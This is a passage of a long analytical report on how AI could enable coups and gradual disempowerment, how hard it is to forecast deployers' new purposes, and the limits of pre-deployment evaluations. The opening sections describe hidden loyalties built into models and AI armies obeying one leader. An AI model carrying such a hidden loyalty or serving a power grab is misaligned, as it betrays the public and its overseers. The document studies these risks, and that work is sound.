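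Finally, a few people might have exclusive access to the strongest systems. When everyone has similar AI, rivals can keep each other in check. But companies use new models internally for months before releasing them, and may never release the ones best at hacking or weapons research. A chief executive could cite productivity to demand unrestricted access, and a head of state could cite national security.

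These risks reinforce one another. If a company's AI researchers openly obey only its chief executive, the chief executive could have them build a hidden loyalty into the next model, and an army might then buy that model.

### Ordinary reasons for wanting obedient systems

The early steps can happen without a leader who wants to seize power. In one of Forethought's illustrations, a company builds an AI system to replace its senior engineers. Some staff want it to refuse unethical requests as well as illegal ones, but managers argue that this would slow the work down, and win. The managers wanted productivity, but the company now has an AI workforce that will follow unethical instructions as long as they are legal.

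In an equally undramatic military example, a head of state facing a dangerous rival wants new robots in service quickly and says they should obey the commander-in-chief, as soldiers do. Davidson points out that the armed forces have never expected a drone to check whether an order is legal, because that was the human operator's job. If the army removes the operator and still doesn't require the machine to check, nobody does. Davidson thinks a robot army that obeyed only the president would violate the intent of the US Constitution, but is not confident that the text forbids it.

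These leaders could therefore truthfully say no if a reviewer asked whether they planned a coup. The reviewer would still know little about what they or their successors might do five years later with an AI workforce that never refuses orders.

### Does opportunity create ambition?

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, writing for Forethought, suggest that leaders "might only contemplate seizing power if they are presented with a clear opportunity". They see this as a reason for hope. If many potential plotters are opportunists, then safeguards that keep them from coming across an easy opportunity could prevent most attempts, even if a determined leader could remove those safeguards. But the claim also implies that growing capability can lead someone who had never considered seizing power to attempt it.

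The claim has a weaker and a stronger reading. On the weaker reading, the leader always would have liked more power but dismissed the idea as hopeless or too dangerous, just as the police chief in the earlier example never considered searching old footage while it cost too much. AI changes the odds without changing the leader's values. On the stronger reading, the opportunity changes the values themselves. For example, once it becomes easy to stay in office, a president who sincerely believed in handing over power might come to think the country cannot do without them. Forethought's argument needs only the weaker reading, and Forethought gives no direct evidence for either.

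Fear, like temptation, could lead deployers to seek power they had not sought before. A commenter on the online post of *AI-Enabled Coups* remarked that people who fear the other side will seize power may start to want more of it themselves. For example, a party leader might demand control of military AI only to keep it from an opponent, who would then have good reason to do the same.

Experiments give limited support to the idea that gaining power changes what people want. In *Leader Corruption Depends on Power and Testosterone*, Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues (2015) had people play games for money in which a leader decided the payouts. Leaders with more followers, or more ways to take money, more often enriched themselves at the group's expense. Honest leaders behaved better at first, but power still affected them. However, leaders who took the money may have wanted it before the game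 began.

Some better-known findings about power have replicated poorly. In *Power Posing* (2010), Carney, Cuddy and Yap reported that people who briefly held expansive postures felt more powerful, took more risks and showed hormonal changes. Ranehill, Dreber and colleagues (2015) repeated the test on 200 people, nearly five times as many, and found an effect only on how powerful people said they felt. Neither line of research involved a decision comparable to overthrowing a government.

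### A slower route with no plot

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how people could lose control of their institutions even if nobody set out to take it from them. They call an institution "aligned" to the extent that it gives people what they want. They argue that economies, cultures and states are fairly well aligned today because people steer them deliberately, for instance by voting or choosing what to buy, and because these institutions need human labour and thought, so they have to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and willing to cooperate.

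Kulveit and colleagues think the second reason is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it. Wages have made up around 60% of US national income for over a century, and consumer spending accounts for about 70%. Such an economy responds to people's needs because they do most of the work and buying. If AI did the work, wages would shrink, and businesses would have less reason to make what ordinary people want.

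States depend on people for taxes, for soldiers and police, and for officials who apply the law with some judgement. AI could reduce all three kinds of dependence. A government that taxed AI companies instead of workers would have less reason to train workers. Automated police would break up a protest without the hesitation human officers might feel. Elections might continue as before, but if politicians relied on AI to propose, draft and explain laws, they and the voters would have much less to decide.

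Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one institution to correct another can shift the burden instead of removing it. If a government taxed AI companies and shared out the money, citizens who used to fund the state would live on its payments. The state would gain economic leverage over them, and they would depend even more on its continuing goodwill. Companies can also influence the institutions meant to correct them, as the tobacco industry did when it used its money for decades to shape public policy and attitudes.

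In what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people lose their say over where society is going even as they grow richer and receive better public services. In absolute disempowerment, AI businesses outbid people for land and energy, and some people can no longer afford necessities. Either could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its deployer asked.

Drago and Laine make a closely related argument in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), with more emphasis on money. They hold that powerful organisations look after ordinary people because those people bring in taxes or profits and can threaten the organisations' hold on power. Silicon Valley companies gave free meals and laundry service to programmers, who were scarce. Governments build schools partly because educated people pay more tax. Once AI does the work, parents may still want human teachers, but the state will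 have lost a financial reason to pay for schools.

Whether this amounts to a changed objective depends on why the government was building schools. If ministers only wanted revenue and re-election, their objective stays the same and schools stop being a useful means to it. If they valued education for its own sake, a fall in the tax revenue from schooling would not alone change their minds. Even in this second case, Kulveit and colleagues expect selection to have an effect, because those who resist the pressure to automate eventually lose out to those who don't. A country's objectives could then change because different ministers were in charge, even if no individual minister's objectives changed.

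### What oil states show

The main evidence for this argument comes from *rentier states*, governments funded largely by payments for a resource such as oil rather than by taxes. In 1970 the economist Hossein Mahdavy observed that such a government could expand, buy off pressure groups and suppress dissidents without taxing its citizens, which made it more independent of them. Later scholars summed up the idea as "no representation without taxation", a reversal of the American revolutionaries' slogan.

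Researchers still disagree about how far this holds. Ross (2013), in *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, reviewed the research and found robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian governments last longer. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, thought that earlier studies had mistaken lasting differences between countries for effects of oil. They compared each country with its own past and found no sign that resource wealth held back democracy. Their data ran from 1800 to 2006, according to a reply by Andersen and Ross.

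Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, find that oil's political effects vary greatly by region. Since the early 1980s, oil producers in Latin America have become democratic, while those in the Middle East have stayed autocratic. They conclude that any political curse is overwhelmingly confined to the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. They also argue that the small Gulf principalities distort the sample, because only some such states survived to be counted. After correcting for this, they no longer find a curse. In some places oil may even have helped new democracies last.

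Dictatorships with similar resource income can have very different outcomes for their people. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each received slightly over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had kept the same ruler since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109, and most people remained extremely poor.

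Eibl and Hertog (2024), in *From Rents to Welfare*, attribute generosity like Oman's to fear of revolt. Oil-state rulers who faced movements that wanted to overthrow the whole system used welfare to win over the population. Drago and Laine accept this but take little comfort from it, since a government with AI surveillance and autonomous drones would have less reason to fear a revolt, and so less reason to provide welfare.

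Norway's experience supports a more hopeful view. It had a stable democracy, a capable civil service and active news media before it discovered oil, and its citizens have benefited from the money. Drago and Laine also cite a study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. The countries with the leading AI companies may be more like Norway than Equatorial Guinea, so the analogy with oil gives less reason for alarm about them than the phrase "intelligence curse" suggests.

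Oil is also an imperfect test in the other direction, because every oil state still needs human soldiers, police and officials. None of them shows what a government would do if it needed hardly anyone. The research makes it plausible that a government with independent income can neglect its people without serious consequences for itself. Whether it does so seems to depend on its institutions and the threats it faces.

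### Rivals, courts and distance

Arms manufacturers already make everything an army needs to overthrow a government, yet Davidson knows of none that has tried. A conspiracy would have to include both the soldiers who operate the weapons and the several companies that supply them. Having several AI developers might provide the same protection, because one developer's models could check another's and no single company could control every military system.

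Forethought replies that the number of leading developers may fall. As of April 2025, only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever led the rankings on GPQA Diamond, a difficult science test, and rising training costs favour the largest companies. A developer that automated its research first might pull far ahead, or a government might merge the leading projects for security. These are forecasts, and competition could last. But rivalry between companies does little to stop a president from seeking power openly, because the president could buy robots from five suppliers and require every robot to obey presidential commands.

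Courts, elections and public anger might stop that president. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises gradual scenarios, such as Kulveit and colleagues', in which each change makes the next one worse and society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. People also respond to what they expect to happen. Customers who expect a sound bank to fail, for example, can ruin it by rushing to withdraw their money. Fear of AI could likewise set off strikes, new laws or serious conflict long before AI replaced most workers.

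The cases earlier in this account partly support Jedlička. Hundreds of American towns dropped their number-plate cameras within a year, and Google's employees pressured the company into leaving Project Maven. But the Pentagon continued the project with other contractors. The employees had leverage because Google needed them, and AI that can do their jobs would weaken that leverage. Public resistance is most likely to work early, while the people resisting are still hard to replace.

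Current systems are also far less capable than those Forethought describes. Davidson and his co-authors wrote in April 2025 that all three of their risks depended on AI far more capable than anything then available, and that two of them, open and hidden loyalty, would also require governments or armies to deploy it in important roles. AI now does a substantial share of the research at some leading companies, which matters for hidden loyalty and exclusive access. Project Maven has shown that armies can do targeting work with far fewer people, which leaves fewer in a position to object. But armies and governments still need those people, along with soldiers, judges and tax officials.

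Even rapid progress would not establish the whole argument. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) insist in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that every step towards permanent disempowerment needs its own evidence. People may hand important decisions to AI and lose much of their influence, yet still be able to take those decisions back. The loss becomes permanent only if they no longer have a realistic way to do so. Current evidence that people will hand over decisions is far stronger than the evidence that they will be unable to take them back.

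### Did they want power all along?

The remaining objection is that the danger is real but nobody's objective would change. The president who seizes power with robots may always have wanted to rule without opposition and been waiting for the means. Davidson comes close to this view in the interview, saying that very many people want more power, that many of them will have a lot of control over AI, and that it is believable some of them would use it. This view fits the known cases in policing and war, where most deployers wanted the result before they had the system.

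A modest reply is that people can want more power without intending to overthrow a constitution, just as many people would like to be rich but few plan a robbery. The opportunity can give them that specific aim. Jedlička cites the historian Alex Roland, who argued that a technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it. Someone may first make that decision after the door has opened. But the aim can also come first, since people who already want the power a technology would give them may pay others to develop it.

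If would-be dictators have fixed ambitions, it makes sense for anyone trying to prevent a coup to examine leaders' pasts, and to worry most about those who have already attacked courts or refused to accept election results. If opportunity creates many of the attempts, a clean record is less reassuring, and limiting what any one leader can do with AI becomes more important. A leader with a clean record could still have existing ambitions, since ambition that has never had an outlet leaves little evidence, and could also develop new ones when given the opportunity.

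### Evidence that would help decide

As with other deployers, the most useful evidence would be what leaders give up. A president who buys the most effective military AI, with legal checks included, may simply want a strong army. If the president instead chooses a less effective system because it obeys the president personally, that trades military effectiveness for loyalty, which ordinary military aims do not explain well. The same applies to a chief executive who accepts slower research so that fewer colleagues can see what the strongest model is doing.

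Timing would help show whether the opportunity AI creates leads people to seek power or only serves ambitions they already had. If leaders with long records of respecting courts and elections began to resist them soon after automating their security forces, while similar leaders without such forces did not, the opportunity would look like a cause of their ambition. If nearly all attempts to seize power came from people who had already tried to weaken their opponents by conventional means, AI would look more like a new way to pursue an existing aim. Coups in established democracies are so rare that either pattern could take decades to show up, unless AI makes them much more common.

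The slower argument is easier to test because it concerns many countries over many years. Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of government revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, while oil supplies about 30% of Norway's and 75% of Saudi Arabia's. If AI companies drove the corporate tax share up towards those levels, that would show that governments depended less on workers, but not that they had stopped caring about workers. To show that, spending on schools and health or protections for voters would have to decline afterwards, and decline more where AI revenue was larger. If countries with large AI revenue used it as Norway has used its oil money, that would count against the argument.

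Kulveit and colleagues propose further measures, including AI's share of national income and the proportion of major company decisions that AI mainly makes. These would track how much people had delegated to AI. To test whether people could reverse that delegation, a government might make a benefits office work without its AI for a week and see whether the staff could still pay everyone.

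## Can new purposes be forecast before deployers adopt them?

Burglary never came up in six years of Danish debate about a police DNA database, but police on Bornholm were using the database against burglars within months of its opening. The new capabilities of Flock's cameras were easier to foresee. Stanley described the company's move towards video and AI image recognition in 2022, about three years before officers could search by typing a description. But his forecast was about the product, and it gave parents in Buford no warning that their school district would use the cameras to check where they lived.

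### Three links

Forecasting a new purpose requires predicting which capability will arrive, which uses it will make possible, and which of those uses a given deployer will adopt. Suppose the council in the earlier example asks an adviser, before it votes on the cameras, whether its police will be tracing people by their clothing within three years. The adviser puts the chance that suitable software arrives at 0.8. If it does, the chance that it works well enough on the council's cameras is 0.5, and if it works, the chance that this particular force adopts it is 0.4. The chance of all three is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.16, so the best forecast is that this force won't be using the software, even though it will probably arrive.

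Errors accumulate in the same way, so modest mistakes in the same direction can change the result substantially. If each of the adviser's figures is 0.1 too low, the true probability is 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.27. If each is 0.1 too high, it is 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.3, or about 0.08.

Predicting that a deployer will adopt some new purpose is much easier than predicting which one. Suppose the same software could serve twenty new purposes, and that once it exists the force has a 0.2 chance (0.5 × 0.4) of adopting each, independently of the others. If the software has a 0.8 chance of existing, the chance that the force adopts at least one new purpose is 0.8 × (1 − 0.8²⁰), or about 0.79. Real adoption decisions are not independent, since a cautious chief might refuse most of the purposes together, and that would lower the figure. The council could still reasonably expect a new purpose while thinking each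 candidate unlikely.

Some new purposes, such as the police use of TraceTogether data in Singapore, need no new capability, so the first link does not apply to them.

### Collingridge's dilemma

The British scholar David Collingridge gave the best-known account of why such forecasts are hard in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He wrote that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen" (quoted in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights*, 2025). Early in a technology's life, people don't know enough about its effects to say what they should change. By the time they can see the effects, businesses and habits depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

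Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 a government could easily have changed how people built and used cars, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution or the effects on social life. Today the effects are obvious, but cars are so widespread that changing how people build and use them is much harder.

Collingridge did not think that better forecasting would solve this. Early on, decision-makers don't know what the possible outcomes are, so they can't assign probabilities to them. He proposed that they make decisions whose mistakes they can discover quickly and undo cheaply. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, write that this includes keeping several technical options available, preferring many small units to a few large ones, and avoiding high fixed costs. A council following this advice might rent thirty cameras for a year before it considered buying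 five hundred.

Genus and Stirling also describe what Collingridge called the hedging circle. Energy planners assume high growth in demand, just in case, and build power stations to meet it. Consumers then use more because supply is plentiful, so the forecast appears correct. A police force that bought spare cameras and storage just in case could similarly find uses for them.

In *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, the philosopher Marvin Croy (1996) objected that reversibility costs money, and that nobody can decide how much to spend on it without some forecast of the mistakes it would correct. He pointed out that the people who could not foresee air pollution in 1908 could not have priced the equipment to monitor it either. The mistakes might also turn out to be trivial, or the goal might be urgent enough to justify a less flexible technology. Croy thought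 foresight comes in degrees, since the effects of the electric car were far easier to predict in 1990 than those of the petrol car were in 1908. He therefore recommended only that some of the options under development be easy to correct.

This objection is right about the drawbacks of reversibility, but keeping a decision reversible requires a less detailed forecast than Croy's argument might suggest. A council that expects the police to find some new purpose can justify a one-year contract without knowing what that purpose will be, whereas it would have to name the purpose to ban it in advance. Genus and Stirling raise the separate problem that Collingridge never explained how to identify the people a technology will affect, or how those people would gain influence over more powerful groups. In the Flock case, many of the people affected were drivers from other towns, who could not vote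 for the council that bought the cameras.

Regulators have done better since 1980 than the dilemma suggests. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, examines several decades of mostly environmental and safety regulation and finds that the dilemma is real but does not make regulation unworkable. Regulators could often control pollution from new technologies because the pollutants themselves were familiar. They also kept civil aviation very safe without understanding every way an aircraft could fail, by building in layers of precaution.

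According to the article, risks proved hardest to manage when a technology gave people a general capability whose effects depended on how they chose to use it, as with smartphones, or when one name covered a loose collection of technologies, as with artificial intelligence. New purposes for AI have both features. No science predicts what a police chief will want to do with AI as reliably as chemists can predict what the exhaust from a new engine will do in the atmosphere.

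The second half of the dilemma also varies from case to case. Lynnwood cancelled its camera contract within a year of switching the cameras on, while Project Maven kept growing after its best-known contractor left. This variation fits the argument in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* that the dilemma depends on human decisions and institutions. The paper also argues that Collingridge never called the dilemma insurmountable. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) similarly criticises AI developers' policies of predicting first and then acting for assuming that their predictions are accurate. It finds few proposals for coordination or crisis management when the predictions are wrong.

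### Which capabilities will arrive

Forecasters have often tried to predict AI progress, and lately they have mostly underestimated it. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts covering the previous 18 months. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI researchers did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests that reading their "six months" as six to 18 months would have worked well.

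A survey of forecasts for the end of 2025 came closer. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast was almost exactly right for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and fairly close on most other tests. The median was 20 points too low on Cybench, which tests hacking skills.

| What people forecast | Expected | What happened | Source |
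|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2025 (survey median) | 40% | 40.7% | Epoch AI |
| OSWorld score on simple computer tasks, end of 2025 (survey median) | 60% | 72.6% | Epoch AI |
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 (Todd) | 32% | 94% by September 2026 | Todd |
| LiveCodeBench Pro programming score, end of 2026 (Todd) | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 | Todd |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours | Reached in April 2026 | Todd |
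| Share of work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 4% | 5.7% | Todd |
| AI solves a famous open mathematics problem (median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | About 2054 | September 2026 | Todd |

The last row is the most striking, because the researchers knew the field well and were still wrong by nearly three decades. Todd, who was more optimistic than most, had given only a 7% chance of such a result by the end of 2027.

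Some forecasts overestimated the pace of progress. *AI 2027*, a scenario that forecasters published in early 2025, described a very fast route to superhuman AI. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure later revised to about 75%. Yet the scenario had the leading AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion, according to Todd. The scenario therefore overestimated how fast the technology would improve but underestimated how much customers would pay for it. A forecast can make opposite errors like these at different steps, and they may go unnoticed if its final answer is roughly correct.

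For most of the history of large language models, overall performance was easier to predict than any particular ability. By 2020 researchers had found that a model's average error in predicting text fell smoothly as developers added computing power and data. The average covers a huge number of small predictions, so surprises tend to cancel out. A particular ability can appear much more suddenly, because many tasks require a model to get every step right. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes a ten-step task only 11% of the time. At 90% per step it completes the task 35% of the time, and at 98% it does so 82% of the time.

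Forecasters later misjudged even the overall trend. Progress sped up after 2024, and Todd admits to often guessing halfway between the old pace and the new one. Todd also took low test scores too literally. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% represents as much improvement as a rise from 10% to 20%. Whether or not forecasters get the trend right, a council needs to forecast a specific ability, which is harder to predict, such as whether software will pick out a man in a particular hat from poor footage at night. A model's average score is little help in predicting that.

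AI systems are now among the best forecasters. They took first, second and fifth place in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest, in September 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, far too little to be statistically significant. In the second quarter of 2025 they had led by 20 points. In July the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported a similar result on a separate test. A council that could never have afforded a team of superforecasters may soon be able to put hundreds of questions to an AI system cheaply.

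These systems are also weak at forecasting AI progress, the subject that matters here. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year. Some experts think a single large mistake affected many related questions, in which case future forecasts may be fine. Others suspect that the usual method, which starts from how often something has happened before, works badly in a field changing this fast.

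### Which uses a capability makes possible

People who try to list future uses often say they are not predicting anything. *Anticipatory governance*, as the political scientist David Guston describes it, combines foresight with public engagement and with bringing social questions into laboratories, so that a society can guide a technology while it is still easy to change. Genus and Stirling explain that the related movement for responsible innovation also aims to explore possibilities instead of making predictions. On this view, a council's workshop on police cameras could be useful even if none of its scenarios came true, because the council would have thought about what it wanted. But that makes it hard to judge whether a given workshop was useful.

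The Delphi method is a common way to gather expert opinion. A panel answers the same questions over several rounds, and its members see a summary of the others' answers between rounds. *Governing rapid technological change* (2025) used a version of this method to study the future of European AI governance, and it describes the use of foresight in technology policy as piecemeal. A Delphi panel can show where experts agree, but the mathematics survey shows that a large group of experts can agree on an answer that is wrong by decades.

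Language models can produce much longer lists. In *ExploreGen*, Herdel, Šćepanović and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 for uses of facial recognition in 46 areas of life, such as education and border control. Each use had to specify the area, the purpose, the capability, who would use the system and whom it would affect. Buford's residency checks fit this format (schools, detecting residency fraud, reading number plates, school police, pupils' families), so it is plausible that a similar list for plate readers would have included them.

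GPT-4 produced 138 uses and labelled eight of them unlikely. A majority of the study's participants judged the remaining 130 realistic. Herdel and colleagues also found 75 distinct uses in a review of 97 articles, and reported that the list covered 96% of those uses. One of the three it missed was smart glasses that display the names and social media activity of people the wearer looks at. Sixteen uses on the list, including checking the identities of asylum seekers, did not appear in any of the three million papers they searched.

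Herdel and colleagues counted loose matches towards the 96%, so "detect fatigue in individuals" matched a use about tired drivers, and they acknowledge that nobody could cover every possible use. GPT-4 may also have seen many of the same ideas in its training data. The comparison therefore shows that the model can recall and organise uses people had already thought of, which would save a reviewer a lot of work, but not that it can foresee new ones.

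Twelve developers and thirteen compliance experts also rated the uses. The compliance experts considered more than a third very likely to be widely adopted, and the developers about a quarter. Nobody checked which uses organisations later adopted. At least two out of three experts agreed with the model's assessment of a use's legal risk 94.5% of the time, but the experts saw the model's answer before giving their own, and agreement among the three was only moderate.

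Some forecasting companies give their systems only snapshots of past data and then ask about events whose outcomes are known, according to Hindustan Times. The same method would better test whether new purposes can be forecast. Researchers could give a model only text written before a technology's launch, ask it to list the technology's uses, and compare the list with what deployers did in the five years after launch.

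A list of possible uses also helps only if developers read it. One developer in the study found the 138 uses overwhelming, and another said that developers usually start with a use someone has given them and treat risks as an afterthought. Herdel and colleagues cite research on 32,000 model cards, the documents that describe published models, in which only 17% to 23% of the cards had completed sections on intended uses and on risks.

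### Which uses a deployer will adopt

Forecasting contests include some questions about what organisations will decide. *FutureEval Spring Results* mentions one on whether OpenAI would file to go public by 15 March 2026. The 2026 State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* forecasts that Visa or Mastercard will make a rule about who is liable when an AI agent buys something, and the report's authors will grade that forecast in 2027. Organisations have to announce decisions like these. A police force that begins using AI to search for protesters does not file a document with a regulator, so skill at forecasting announced decisions might not carry over to forecasting unannounced ones.

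The question is also conditional, because a council wants to know what its police will do *if* they get the new software. Astral Codex Ten reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them, about a year before the article. The experts expected gradual improvement but thought the systems were still behind the best human forecasters.

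Even an accurate conditional forecast could mislead the council. Police forces that buy face-matching software early may be the ones whose chiefs already wanted to monitor protests. A forecaster could then correctly say that a force with the software will probably use it on protesters, even though buying it didn't change what the chief wanted. Researchers would need to see the same force with and without the software to find out what the purchase itself would cause. The institute is studying this problem with a computer strategy game, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and watch what happens.

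A use can be possible and still fail to attract users. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Perplexity both struggled to attract users to web browsers that could act on a user's behalf. Walmart had disappointing results selling goods through OpenAI's Instant Checkout, but did better with an assistant in its own app, which about half of the app's users have tried. Vague forecasts of new purposes are more often right than specific ones, but they are less useful to a reviewer. For example, a forecast that Walmart would use AI to sell groceries would have been correct, but a forecast that its customers would buy through ChatGPT would have been mostly wrong.

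Forecasts can start from past behaviour. At least 1.3% of the agencies using Flock ran searches connected with protests. With thousands of agencies, it was close to certain that some would do this, but the chance for a randomly chosen agency was only about one in 77, or higher if many officers disguised their reasons. A reviewer could adjust that figure using facts about the agency, such as whether its officers already photograph demonstrations. The adoption rule described earlier could also help if someone estimated the benefit, cost and expected penalty for a hundred forces before a new tool went on sale, then later checked which of them adopted it. The estimates would not be perfect, since nobody could have used the rule to pick out Bornholm's police from the other Danish forces.

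### When a mostly wrong list is still useful

Suppose a reviewer thinks of 200 possible new uses for a camera network and flags 60 of them as worth a warning. The police later adopt 10 of the 200, including 7 that the reviewer flagged.

| | Police adopt it | Police don't adopt it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the warning list | 7 | 53 | 60 |
| Not on the list | 3 | 137 | 140 |
| Total | 10 | 190 | 200 |

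Only 7 of the 60 warnings are right (about 12%), so a police chief could fairly complain about the number of false warnings. The list still includes 7 of the 10 uses that were adopted, while 60 uses drawn at random would have included only 3 on average. Listed uses are also more than five times as likely to be adopted as unlisted ones (12% against 2%).

Whether this is good enough depends on the cost of examining uses and the harm it prevents. Suppose examining each use properly costs 1,000, and examining one that the police go on to adopt prevents a fixed amount of harm. Examining the 60 listed uses costs 60,000 and catches 7 that are adopted, so it is worthwhile if the harm prevented is worth more than about 8,600 per adopted use. Examining the other 140 costs another 140,000 and catches the remaining 3, so it is worthwhile only if that harm is worth more than about 46,700 per adopted use.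 Between those two amounts, examining only the listed uses is better than examining all 200 or none. If a use could send innocent people to prison, the council should probably examine all 200.

False alarms matter less when the response takes no work until the police act. The council could require in its approval that the police ask before starting any of the 60 uses. The 53 that never happen would then take little work beyond writing them down, and the council would decide on the other 7 when the police asked. False alarms would matter much more if the council paid for technical safeguards against every use, or if councillors grew so tired of warnings that they stopped reading them. EU law already expects providers of high-risk systems to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, so in many cases somebody has to draw up a list anyway.

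The example favors the reviewer by assuming that the 200 uses include every one the police adopt. If the police also adopt five that nobody thought of, the 60 warnings cover only 7 of the 15 adopted uses, or 47%, and even examining all 200 would miss a third. To cover those five, the council would need a rule that doesn't depend on a list, such as requiring the police to ask the council before they start any use it has not approved.

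## Do evaluations and reviews before deployment catch new purposes?

Evaluations and reviews before deployment catch some new purposes, mainly those that need new software or belong to a category that a law already lists. Reviewers can test what a model can do, or they can assess the use that a developer or deployer has described. Both methods work poorly when a deployer finds a new purpose for an unchanged system, and both usually miss a change in the deployer's objective.

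### What a test of a model measures

In a capability evaluation, testers give a model tasks, such as finding security flaws in a program, and score the results. A score applies to the conditions of the test, including the tools the model had and the number of attempts it could make. Developers compare the scores with thresholds they chose in advance. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires adequate safeguards before the company deploys a model with "High" capability, which could make existing routes to severe harm easier. A model with "Critical" capability could open new routes to severe harm, and also needs safeguards during development.

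OpenAI tracks three areas in this way: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself. To qualify, a risk has to be new and severe, among other things, and its harm has to be either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. These criteria make sense for a company trying to prevent catastrophes, but they exclude most changes of purpose and much of what a town council would worry about. When Buford's school police began using number-plate cameras to check where pupils lived, any harm fell on one family at a time, and the district could reverse its decisions. The risk wasn't new either, because officers could have done the same checks by sitting outside people's houses.

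OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework and deals with it partly through usage rules, such as restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying. A usage rule seems better suited to this risk than a test, because writing a moving appeal for a charity takes much the same ability as writing one for a candidate.

An evaluation estimates p, the chance that a use succeeds, in the adoption rule described earlier (p × B − C − E > 0). It doesn't measure B, which depends on what the deployer values, or E, the expected penalty. Two police forces could buy the same model with the same scores, and only one might have a chief who wants a list of demonstrators. A low score is more useful than a high one because a force won't adopt a purpose that the software plainly can't serve, but this holds only until the software improves.

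Evaluations also miss some of the model behavior they are meant to test. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited use by the company's own staff revealed kinds of failure that its existing pre-deployment tests had missed. The company paused access and built new tests. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports that Anthropic argued in November 2026 that single-question tests may not reveal how a model behaves as a conversation develops.

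### Abilities that arrive after the test

A system can gain abilities even if nobody retrains the model. Arthur Goemans and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, call these "non-model gains" in a June 2026 paper, *Position* (not the age estimation paper discussed earlier). They describe three main sources.

*Inference gain* comes from giving the model more computing power while it works, so it can reason for longer or make more attempts. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Gemini 3, a generally stronger model, on several tests by producing 1.5 to 2.5 times as much text. *Systems gain* comes from the tools and software around the model. Google DeepMind's Big Sleep, which joined a language model to a code browser and a debugger, was the first agent of its kind to find a previously unknown software flaw. *Asset gain* comes from something the testers didn't have, such as classified data or special hardware.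 A police force makes an asset gain when it links its cameras to driving-licence photographs that the developer may not have had for testing.

Repeated attempts can make a new purpose worthwhile. Suppose software has a 0.2 chance of tracing a witness in one attempt, success is worth 50,000 to the police force, and the work costs 25,000 plus 500 per attempt. With one attempt, the force would expect to lose 15,500 (0.2 × 50,000 − 25,500). With ten independent attempts, and a way to recognise a correct result, the chance of success rises to 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.89, and the force would expect to gain about 14,600. A reviewer who saw only the score for one attempt would have thought the use not worth adopting.

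Developers try to allow for such gains. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, their policies typically include an intention to test models in a way that doesn't underestimate what they can do. But Goemans and colleagues doubt that a developer can predict everything customers will build. They suggest estimating what someone with given resources could get from a model in a given time. For the council, that might mean asking what two police technicians could do with the software in a year. The answer would be a much better guide than a laboratory score.

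They also point out that most systems built on leading models don't push the limits of what AI can do. That is reassuring about new weapons, but less so about new purposes, because an ability that is familiar to the industry can still be new to a particular police force. For example, software that picks out a man in a red hat would not worry anyone at an AI laboratory, even if the police force using it had never had that ability before.

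### Following the cameras through the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act comes closer to addressing the problem, because the legal duties that apply to a system depend largely on its intended purpose. The Act calls the company that puts a system on the market its *provider*. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* explains that the intended purpose is the use that the provider specifies in its documents, including the context and conditions of use. A system is high-risk if it is part of certain regulated products, or if its intended purpose is on a list that includes biometric identification, recruitment and several kinds of police work.

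Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must show through a conformity assessment that the system meets the Act's requirements. The provider must also consider *reasonably foreseeable misuse*, meaning use outside the intended purpose that could result from predictable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. A later change is a *substantial modification* if the provider did not plan it in the original assessment and it either affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. The modified system then counts as new and needs its own assessment.

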